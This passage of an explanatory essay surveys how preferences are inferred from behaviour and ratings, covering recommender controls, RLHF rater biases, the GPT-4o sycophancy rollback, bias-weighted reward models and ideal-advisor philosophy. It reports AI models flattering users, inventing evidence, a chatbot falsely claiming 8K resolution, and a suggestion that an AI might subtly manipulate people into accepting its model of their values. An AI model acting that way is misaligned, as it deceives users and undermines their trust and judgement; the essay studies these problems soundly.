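where r(b) is the value of what she wants and r(a) the value of the tempting alternative. If the singer were worth 4.8 to her, she would have to plan over 25. A listener who looks less far ahead keeps accepting, and the service goes on treating her as someone who wants the singer at work.

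A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose pressing it lowers her utility by 0.5, and the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music does. She can press the button and still accept the singer about half the time, so she gives up less to teach the service and needs to plan over only 3.5 recommendations. The model assumes that she knows how much she values each option and that the service accounts for her strategy. A service that interpreted her refusals literally would wrongly infer that she disliked the singer.

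#### Asking in plain language

Many platforms already have buttons for seeing less of something, but people rarely use them. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants complained that such controls were hidden in menus. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead lets users type what they want, for example respectful posts from people who disagree with them. A language model rates in advance how well many items would satisfy many such requests, and a faster program learns to imitate its ratings. The recommender then adds the program's score to its usual prediction of engagement, with a weight that the company or the user could choose.

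They tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with both the filters and typed requests. On seven-point scales, adding requests raised users' sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction with the recommendations from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommendations they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. Users marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% with filters alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

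A typed request is a stated preference, but it has consequences that a survey answer usually lacks. Someone who asks for serious films to impress a researcher gets a screen full of serious films, and can change the request if she doesn't want them. That gives her a reason to be honest, as a binding vote does when economists ask what people would pay. The Letterboxd test provides only part of this incentive, because it lasted half an hour and participants never had to watch anything. A participant can press "Interested" on a three-hour drama in a second, and may still put on a comedy that evening.

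## Ratings used to train language models

Companies that build chatbots show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these quick judgements to train the language model behind the chatbot. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It treats ratings as evidence of what people want, so any bias the raters share can end up in the chatbot.

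### From ratings to a score

The company first fits a reward model, a program that reads a question and an answer and scores the answer. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, as the online textbook RLHF Book explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. This formula is noisy rationality with two options, β set to 1, and scores in place of utilities. If 73% of raters prefer the first of two answers, the formula puts the first answer's score 1 point above the second's. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

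Suppose two answers are equally useful, but 73% of raters pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. The reward model learns to give the longer answer an extra point, just as it would if the added text were helpful. As with the smoker's craving, more data would not correct the mistake.

Training can also turn raters' slight preference into a model's consistent behavior. If raters choose answers with jargon 54% of the time, jargon adds only about 0.2 points to an answer's score. But a language model that learns to maximize its score will add jargon whenever doing so doesn't lower the score in some other way.

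### What raters reward

Raters' bias toward confident answers was one of the first problems researchers documented. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors the researchers found, and they missed more in the assertive answers. Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. A tendency for good answers to sound more assertive could explain the correlation, but not the missed errors. Tone would presumably not have swayed raters who had looked up the facts.

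The problem continued in later models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can teach them to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. People approved of the answers more, although the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct.

Length, lists and jargon are harder to judge, because a longer or more technical answer is sometimes better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 comparisons from a popular training dataset. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4%. To separate these features from quality, they had a language model rewrite answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. They then collected new human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature.

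On average, people slightly disliked the added features in these pairs. The correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model trained on the dataset. Preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. So some of the bias arises when a model learns from the ratings. Perhaps raters had chosen expert answers that happened to contain jargon, and the reward model learned to reward the jargon.

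#### Agreement

People seem to like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it affirmed them too readily, ended up about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers better and trusted it more.

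Nobody in that experiment heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants may have been in the right. But Cheng and colleagues found larger effects in two experiments with 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. If an answer distorts someone's judgement of a dispute, their rating of that answer is poor evidence of what they would want on reflection.

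Raters do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much the answers in three sets of human ratings agreed with the user. In ratings by crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Some of this agreement was appropriate, because users are often right.

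When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap rose to 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. People may tolerate flattery more when it is about them. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the choice of raters caused the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data. This makes it hard to check how common these biases are in the ratings used to train particular chatbots.

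### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This early assessment did not isolate the effect of the buttons. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

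OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If people press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, a model trained on those presses will also do well in a trial that counts them. The testers' unease came from a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI now says it will block a release because of such concerns even when user trials look good. It then puts its own judgement of what is good for users above their immediate ratings.

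### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some raters may have no view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

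Errors like these matter more because they do not average out. The more consistent raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This does not prove that the consistent raters were right, since a rater who gave every request a score of 100 would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

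They also doubt that a more elaborate model of random error would be enough. One person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 on one occasion and 54 on the other. She may have been weighing two real considerations, since the answer was balanced but also evasive. Her ratings contain some information about her values, while the ratings of the greeting probably contain none.

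### Discounting ratings that look biased

A company can try to correct its reward model one feature at a time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added artificial comparisons in which the padded or flattering answer lost, and the reward model's disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards others, so a language model no longer rewarded for length might be rewarded for flattery instead. It also cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters favoured the longer answer.

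Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each rating its own β. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D))),

where t is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β changes around it. In the main experiment, t was 0.40 and k was 30. A rating with a 33% chance of being biased therefore got a β of about 0.89, and one with a 47% chance got about 0.11.

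The effect of β appears in the formula for fitting the reward model. If the chosen answer leads the rejected one by d points, the rating adds a penalty of

−log P, where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)) is the probability of the rater's choice under noisy rationality.

Reducing this penalty increases the chosen answer's lead, with a gradient of size β × (1 − P). When the answers have equal scores, P is one half, so the gradient's size is β/2.

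Suppose four people rate the same pair of answers and three of them fall for a bias. The judge gives each biased rating a β of 0.1 and the sound one a β of 0.9. When the answers start with equal scores, the biased ratings push with a total force of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, and the sound one pushes the other way with 0.45. The answer the sound rating favors moves ahead until the forces balance, at a lead of about 1.7 points. If every rating had a β of 1, the starting forces would be 1.5 and 0.5, and that answer would end up about 1.1 points behind. Giving every rating a β of 0.1 would not help, because the biased ratings would still outweigh the sound one three to one.

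A low β describes someone who chooses almost at random, but a biased rater may choose the wrong answer every time. The method gives her rating little weight and doesn't infer what she would have preferred without the bias.

#### How well it worked

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 questions covering 30 biases, 29 of which the researchers used. A well-known question of this kind describes Linda as a bright, outspoken former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

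The researchers reduced each question to one sound and one biased answer. They simulated human ratings instead of collecting them, usually by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. The table shows how often the trained language models chose the sound answer in CogBias.

| Biased ratings for each sound one | Same β (1) for every rating | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
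| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Other fixed values of β and values assigned at random did about as badly as 1. On BRU, the judge's weights gave 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the other weights. The improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant on BRU because the test had only 21 questions.

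The results depend heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases in CogBias that it identified more than 85% of the time, its weights improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point. With a fixed β the model already got nearly every question wrong, so a poor judge could hardly have lowered accuracy further, though Horter and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that it didn't.

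After the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's tendency to get some types backwards, it could identify the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. The model trained with the judge's help did less well, at 67.6%. Since three in four simulated ratings favoured the wrong answer, the information about which answer was right had to come from the judge. The experiment shows that a good judge can compensate for bad ratings in training, but not that the method can combine a judge's knowledge with something only the raters know, such as what they like.

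### A correct answer is not a taste

Horter and colleagues want to recover the preference a rater would express without the bias. In their data, this "true preference" is the correct answer to a reasoning puzzle. Most people who understood the Linda problem would probably accept the correction, but there is no comparable correct answer when a rater chooses between two condolence letters.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that ratings can play. They may extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about a fact, or carry authority because it is up to the raters to decide. A judge that knows the facts can reasonably discount a rating that serves only as evidence about them. But if a rating expresses what someone wants her own chatbot to be like, the judge needs some other reason to overrule her.

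In one test, Horter and colleagues lowered β according to how likely a question was to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose. Accuracy on BRU fell to 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β, because this discounted raters who had avoided the bias as well as those who had not. Bernheim and Rangel also set aside choices made in suspect situations, but they then use the person's choices in sound ones. Horter and colleagues' judge has to evaluate the chosen answer itself, which requires a view about which answer is better.

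They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that heuristics save people effort, but that this is no reason to pass the resulting biases on to a language model whose advice people may accept without much question.

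The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, but less so for some other biases. BRU's list includes the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing something because of what one has already put into it. Suppose a man asks whether to give up on a boat that he and his late father began building, and he prefers the answer that encourages him to finish it. A judge might mark this as a sunk cost fallacy when the man simply wants to finish what they started. Psychological experiments can show that people often make this mistake, but not that he is making it.

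### Asking raters differently

Designers can also try to get better ratings in the first place. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a delivery game in which players lost 1 point per move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared short stretches of driving. A driver who collects coins while heading the wrong way may have more points but be making worse decisions. A program designed to treat ratings as comparisons of points will infer the wrong preferences if raters are comparing decisions.

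The researchers gave groups of nine people differently worded questions. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved their ratings significantly towards comparing points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge decisions. Training people to use either rule worked better while they stayed in the same game. In a new game, training them to judge decisions had no detectable effect on their ratings, possibly because the training had tired them out.

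Raters who did as they were taught did not always lead to better inferences. People trained to compare points did so, but the program learned the game's true rewards less well from them than from untrained raters. These small experiments used a simple game with a known goal, so they are only indirect evidence about ratings of chatbots.

Another option is to ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who relied on a chatbot for product details. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training on those ratings raised their satisfaction but led them to make worse purchases. In one case, the chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed. When customers instead gave their ratings after seeing a simulation of how their purchase would turn out, training improved both their satisfaction and their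 purchases. Delayed ratings also produced better results in a study with human participants.

Delaying the rating until the customer has used the television helps because a chatbot can raise the customer's hopes but can't change how well the television works. Delay is most useful when the result is easy to check and arrives soon. A smoker who is told that cutting down is enough may not learn for decades whether that was good advice.

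Designers can also influence the ratings by changing the instructions. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) compare RLHF to a survey and to content moderation, since companies use the ratings to decide what a chatbot may say. They point out that companies tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. They find that, by the standards of survey research, current practice is weak on whom the raters represent and on whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to. If a company teaches its raters to prefer short, candid answers, it may get a better chatbot, but the ratings will no longer show whether the raters would have chosen such answers for themselves.

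## Reflection as evidence of what people want

Teaching people what to prefer can hide what they wanted before, but many philosophers hold that a person actually wants what she would want after learning more and thinking it over. Harsanyi's informed preferences are one version of this idea. To apply it, we have to decide what the person learns, how she learns it and whose life she is judging, and the main theories give different answers.

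### From surviving desires to extrapolated wishes

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires one at a time through what he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person calls the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, scolds or rewards her. A desire is irrational if it would fade under this process and rational if it would survive. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him as a child might lose his fear by reminding himself, whenever he meets a friendly dog, how seldom they bite. If a smoker pictured a cancer ward every time she reached for the packet and her desire to smoke never weakened, that desire would pass the test, even if she hated having it.

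In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton asked instead what is good for a person. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill abroad and longs for milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, and for Railton this shows what is good for Lonnie.

Railton treats a person's informed self as an adviser because what the informed self wants for herself suits her own situation, not the person's. Someone who knows everything doesn't need a guidebook, but she would want her ignorant self to buy one. A smoker's informed self might have no cravings and not need nicotine patches, but still want the smoker to use them.

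Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about what goal to give a very powerful AI system. Suppose a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says the man's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B. He extends this to what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The smoker's wish to be someone who doesn't want cigarettes therefore gets special weight, unlike in Brandt's test.

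Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He also wanted it to discount wishes that were self-contradictory ("muddle") or that the extrapolation could not predict reliably ("spread"). A third measure, "distance", was how hard it would be to explain the result to people as they are now.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

An adviser who compares whole lives has to know what each would be like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could know this. Some Amish people don't know how others live, and this is part of what their lives are like, so an adviser with vivid memories of many other lives could not experience an Amish life as they do. She might avoid this problem by living each life without remembering the others, then recovering all the memories together, but Sobel sees little reason to trust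 her judgement just after that.

Connie Rosati adds, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), that what people notice and how they react depend on their character. To appreciate every possible life, the adviser might need traits that the actual person lacks. The adviser could then be a stranger with different tastes, and it is unclear why her advice should have any authority. Sobel worries that such an adviser might even see an ordinary life the way we see life after severe brain damage, and think it not worth living.

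Railton's theory partly addresses the last worry, because his adviser considers what to want assuming she is about to take the actual person's place. She would then have to live with that person's tastes, so she has reason to take them seriously. But this doesn't help her know what every life is like.

Another reply is to require the adviser to know less. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration but nothing about Amish life, and most mistakes about medicines, light bulbs or painkillers are like Lonnie's. The reply is weaker for choices such as whether to have children, where the main difficulty is knowing what each option is like.

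Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggest in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012) that a group of advisers, each familiar with some of the possible lives, could bargain or vote, though the result would depend on who was in the group and how they voted. They also point out that Yudkowsky was proposing a way to find out what to do, whereas Sobel was criticising a definition of what is good for someone. A method can be useful even if its advisers are imperfect.

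Rosati's own solution, in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), is to require that the actual person would accept that the conditions of idealisation give the advice authority. A smoker might trust the advice she would give herself after a month without cigarettes, but not after living a thousand other lives. This rules out advice from an idealised self who has become a stranger to her, but it makes the answer depend on what she happens to trust now.

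*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, and that there may be no fact about which way is right. This objection would remain even if full information were possible. Suppose one procedure teaches a smoker the medical facts and has her go a year without cigarettes, while another teaches her the same facts but lets her keep smoking. She might never want another cigarette after the first procedure, but decide after the second that the pleasure is worth the risk. We could ask a better-informed version of her to choose between the procedures, but we would have to choose a procedure for informing that version too.

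The best reply is that the procedures will often agree. Any sensible way of informing Lonnie would lead him to put down the milk. When the procedures disagree, Carlsmith thinks a person may have to decide for herself what to value, though she can still treat what her possible future selves would say as advice. If an analyst reports a single "informed preference" in such a case, the analyst has made part of that decision for her.

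### An argument about a million dollars

Nobody can run the full experiment, but researchers can get people to think harder about a small choice. They have often used a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first choice, a person can take $1 million for certain or draw one of 100 tickets, of which 10 pay $5 million, 89 pay $1 million and one pays nothing. In the second, she draws one of 100 tickets either way, and can choose a set in which 11 pay $1 million or a set in which 10 pay $5 million, with the rest paying nothing. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

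Expected utility theory does not allow this combination. Writing u(1) for the utility of $1 million, the first choice implies

u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides gives

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

If we leave out the 89 tickets that pay nothing either way, her second choice shows that she prefers the right-hand side to the left. The theory's independence axiom requires her to ignore whatever both options have in common, which here is the 89 tickets. Leonard Savage, who defended the axiom, at first chose as most people do, but he changed his mind after thinking about the tickets and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there was no error, because certainty can be valuable in itself.

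Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked students to make such choices, then gave those who had broken the axiom an argument for it and those who had obeyed it an argument against it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. Because the arguments went both ways, a general wish to please the experimenter would not have favoured either pattern. Humphrey and Kruse have since replicated the result in two larger studies, according to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026).

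In the 1970s, some of Allais's followers collected people's reflective judgements as well as their choices, and used the judgements to identify a group of rational participants (Mongin 2019). Mongin argues that if members of this group endorse a rule, their endorsement supports the rule in a way that choices alone cannot. This works only if the experimenter can identify rational people without assuming the rule. Otherwise the experiment would only confirm what the experimenter already believed.

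### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants endorsed rules before they knew which choices would test them. The main study had 110 participants, mostly Ohio State undergraduates. The researchers illustrated six rules with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. To endorse a rule, a participant had to let it make a choice that might determine her payment, instead of making that choice herself.

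Participants also considered six opposite rules. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite ones about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything. But those who endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who did not endorse it.

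One participant preferred a 20% chance of $10 to a 40% chance of $6 when a third lottery, a 20% chance of $7, was also available. With only the first two available, she preferred the 40% chance of $6. But she had endorsed the rule that removing an option she didn't choose should make no difference. The researchers showed participants such conflicts and let them change either choice, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

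| Rule that the participant endorsed and broke | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Ignore options you didn't choose | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The remaining cases were mostly people who changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

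The conflicts people left alone are hard to interpret, because some participants may have accepted a little inconsistency and others may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last. That increase was not statistically significant, but a version with more conflicts to consider had a significant increase, from 33% to 65%.

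The independence axiom did worse in a follow-up with 500 people online. When participants' choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. They did the same for the axiom's opposite, also 31% of the time. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while above-average scorers did each about equally often. If a rule gets its authority from the endorsement of reflective people, this result gives little support to independence.

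Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, giving less weight to people who had broken many rules. They found that participants were reliably more likely to revise their choices to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and ignoring unchosen options. The lack of evidence for the other four is partly due to limited data. For instance, only seven conflicts involved the opposite of the rule that people should choose the same way each time.

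They then tested the rule about unchosen options on 451 new participants online. People who had endorsed and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory study, the figures were 71% and 17%, so the effect is real but may be much smaller than it first appeared. In the new study, 51% of participants also endorsed the opposite rule, which suggests that many did not understand what they were agreeing to.

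Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the axiom, or it may be too complicated for them to see that they have broken it. An analyst should respect the choices in the first case but might correct them in the second. Slovic and Tversky's students mostly kept breaking the axiom after reading a plain argument for it, which favours the first explanation.

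### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, wanted a better measure of how much risk people would accept in their retirement savings. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between investments that would determine how much they could spend each year from age 65. They described some investments in two ways, such as a 50% chance of a 50% chance of an outcome and a 25% chance of the same outcome.

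When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers put both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in each. Students could change either answer, both or neither. As a control, about half of the screens showed answers that already agreed. The main results come from the 237 students who returned two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. They revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of consistent ones.

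Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between answers to differently presented questions fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. People kept breaking one rule, which requires ignoring outcomes that could have happened but no longer can. Someone who thinks a modest pension feels worse after narrowly missing a large one may have a good reason to break it.

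The control shows that students did not change their answers merely because somebody asked. They might still have wanted to look consistent, which would also lead them to revise conflicting answers and leave matching ones alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better check, since someone who only wanted to look consistent would have revised her choices to fit those too. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both main approaches to these experiments involve some "education" or "preaching".

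Benjamin and colleagues estimated that random variation in the students' answers fell by 70%, but found no systematic change in the average student's caution. Their estimates of average caution were imprecise. If the result holds, reflection helps most in measuring what an individual wants, and a planner who only needs the average for a large group may lose little by using first answers.

Benjamin and colleagues assume that each round of reconsideration brings people closer to what they would want under ideal conditions, an idea they model partly on Railton's adviser. But in an hour-long laboratory session, people mostly learn that two of their answers conflict. Lonnie's answers would not conflict, because he would ask for milk however the waiter phrased the question.

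### Preferences about preferences

A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes has a preference about her preferences, or a meta-preference. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that inferring preferences requires assumptions that behaviour cannot supply, and Armstrong has proposed using meta-preferences to supply some of them. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he describes a simple model in which an AI starts from a person's behavioural preferences and corrects them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one, and higher-level preferences always take priority over lower-level ones.

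Suppose a dinner guest avoids the largest slice of cake out of politeness, like the guest who left the last apple. She takes the medium slice when there are also a large and a small one, but the small slice when the large one has gone. She also wants her choices not to depend on options she doesn't take, which would keep her from behaving like the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who in a well-known joke orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. If this second-level preference overrules her choices of cake, the AI has to treat one of them as a mistake. But on reflection she thinks that manners are a good exception to the rule, and this third-level preference overrules the second, so both choices stand.

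Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually held themselves to the rule she makes an exception to, but they did so in a laboratory. Picking a lottery on a screen doesn't make anyone look greedy, so people can sincerely endorse a rule in an experiment and still have good reasons to break it at dinner.

#### Building one utility function

Armstrong later developed this into a research programme, which he explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He starts with "partial preferences", judgements that a person makes within a small mental model of a situation. Someone planning a trip to the cinema might compare going alone with going with a friend, and leave out almost everything else. Armstrong's normative assumption is that these internal judgements make up a person's preferences, even when their words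 or actions differ.

The AI would extend the partial preferences to new situations, give each a weight and combine them. Meta-preferences would raise or lower the weights, so a weak one need not overrule a strong ordinary desire. Suppose the smoker's desire for a cigarette has a weight of 6 and her desire for health a weight of 4. Her wish to be free of the craving reduces its weight by a fraction m, so the AI concludes that she prefers to quit if

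6 × (1 − m) < 4,

which means that m has to be more than one-third. If her wish is strong enough to halve the craving's weight, the craving counts for 3 and she prefers to quit. If it takes off only a fifth, the craving counts for 4.8 and she prefers to smoke.

Observation might show how strongly she holds each preference, but someone has to decide how to translate that strength into m. Armstrong accepts that the design contains arbitrary choices. He aims for an adequate result that avoids disasters, and doubts that a uniquely correct one exists.

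He prefers this messy process to letting people reflect until their preferences and meta-preferences agree. A person could reach that agreement by having very simple preferences, or by caring about nothing. If people who started with very different preferences all reached the same simple end point, he argues, reflection would have thrown away most of what they cared about.

#### What critics object to

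Some people have ignorant or cruel meta-preferences. For example, a man's upbringing might have taught him to be ashamed of loving music and to wish he didn't. When a critic raised this kind of worry, Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences in such cases. That seems right for the music lover, but it means the designer decides whether to trust the man's ordinary preferences or his meta-preferences.

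Another critic doubted that an AI could extend partial preferences very far. Many people value conscious experience, for instance, but nobody knows how to tell which physical systems have it. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

People may also reject the result just because a machine tells them it is what they really want. Armstrong suggests involving them in the process. He has also suggested that if the result were fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people towards accepting it. A critic replied that people who found out would rebel more and trust the AI less. A manipulated person's agreement would also no longer be evidence that the AI had understood her.

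Another critic argued that once we have chosen a model of a person and a way of combining her preferences, there are no "actual" preferences to check the result against. Armstrong largely accepts this and says he is synthesising a utility function, not discovering one. His position then resembles Sugden's view that the corrected health utilities are an index somebody constructs for a purpose.

### When values do not share a scale

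Armstrong wants a utility function partly because he thinks anyone without one will lose things they value for no reason, as when Lichtenstein and Slovic's student could be led through a circular series of trades. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rational person doesn't need a utility function.

They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. If she thought them equally good, an extra $1,000 for staying would settle the matter, but it may well not. In that case, no utility function can represent her view. It would have to give the two options the same number, because she ranks neither above the other. Staying with the extra $1,000 would then have a higher number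 than moving, even though she doesn't prefer it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and Petersen showing that she can keep a trader from exploiting her if she refuses any option she ranks below one she has already given up. Without this rule, she might swap staying with $1,000 for moving, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swap moving for staying without the money. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she would have lost $1,000. With the rule, she refuses the second swap because she has already given up staying with $1,000, which she prefers to staying without it.

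*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Some of them may have been careless, so the share with such gaps could be lower.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference only ranks one option above another and doesn't include the reason. Suppose two women choose the same quiet flat, one because she works nights and the other because she is hiding from a former partner. If a noisier flat with a guarded entrance becomes available, the first will stay and the second may move. An analyst who recorded only their identical choices could not have predicted this difference.

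They suggest modelling decisions in three steps. A person first judges the options by separate standards, such as honesty, beauty or health. She then weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts. A utility function represents at most the result of the weighing. In narrow settings such as buying groceries, that result may be all an analyst needs, because people are usually willing to trade price against quality. The renters who accurately reported how they weighed nine features of a home seem to have been making similar trade-offs.

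Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution. Such preferences work when people change their minds because they have learned something. But someone may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or get used to an oppressive situation and stop wanting to leave. Their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones, so more information would not show which to follow. People who set limits on their phone use face a small version of this problem.

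When a person's preferences conflict, her reasons might help to decide between them. Li describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues (2025) to rely on values that come with a justification, because preferences without one can result from manipulation or addiction. A smoker could justify quitting by citing her health and her children, while her only reason for the next cigarette might be that she wants it. But another smoker might say that cigarettes are her one daily pleasure, and somebody would have to judge whether that is a good enough reason.

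Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role and agreed by the people they affect, rather than try to maximise anyone's utility function. Such an assistant would not need to calculate what a cigarette is worth to the smoker, but when she asks it to order another carton, it would still have to decide whether to mention that she said she wanted to quit.
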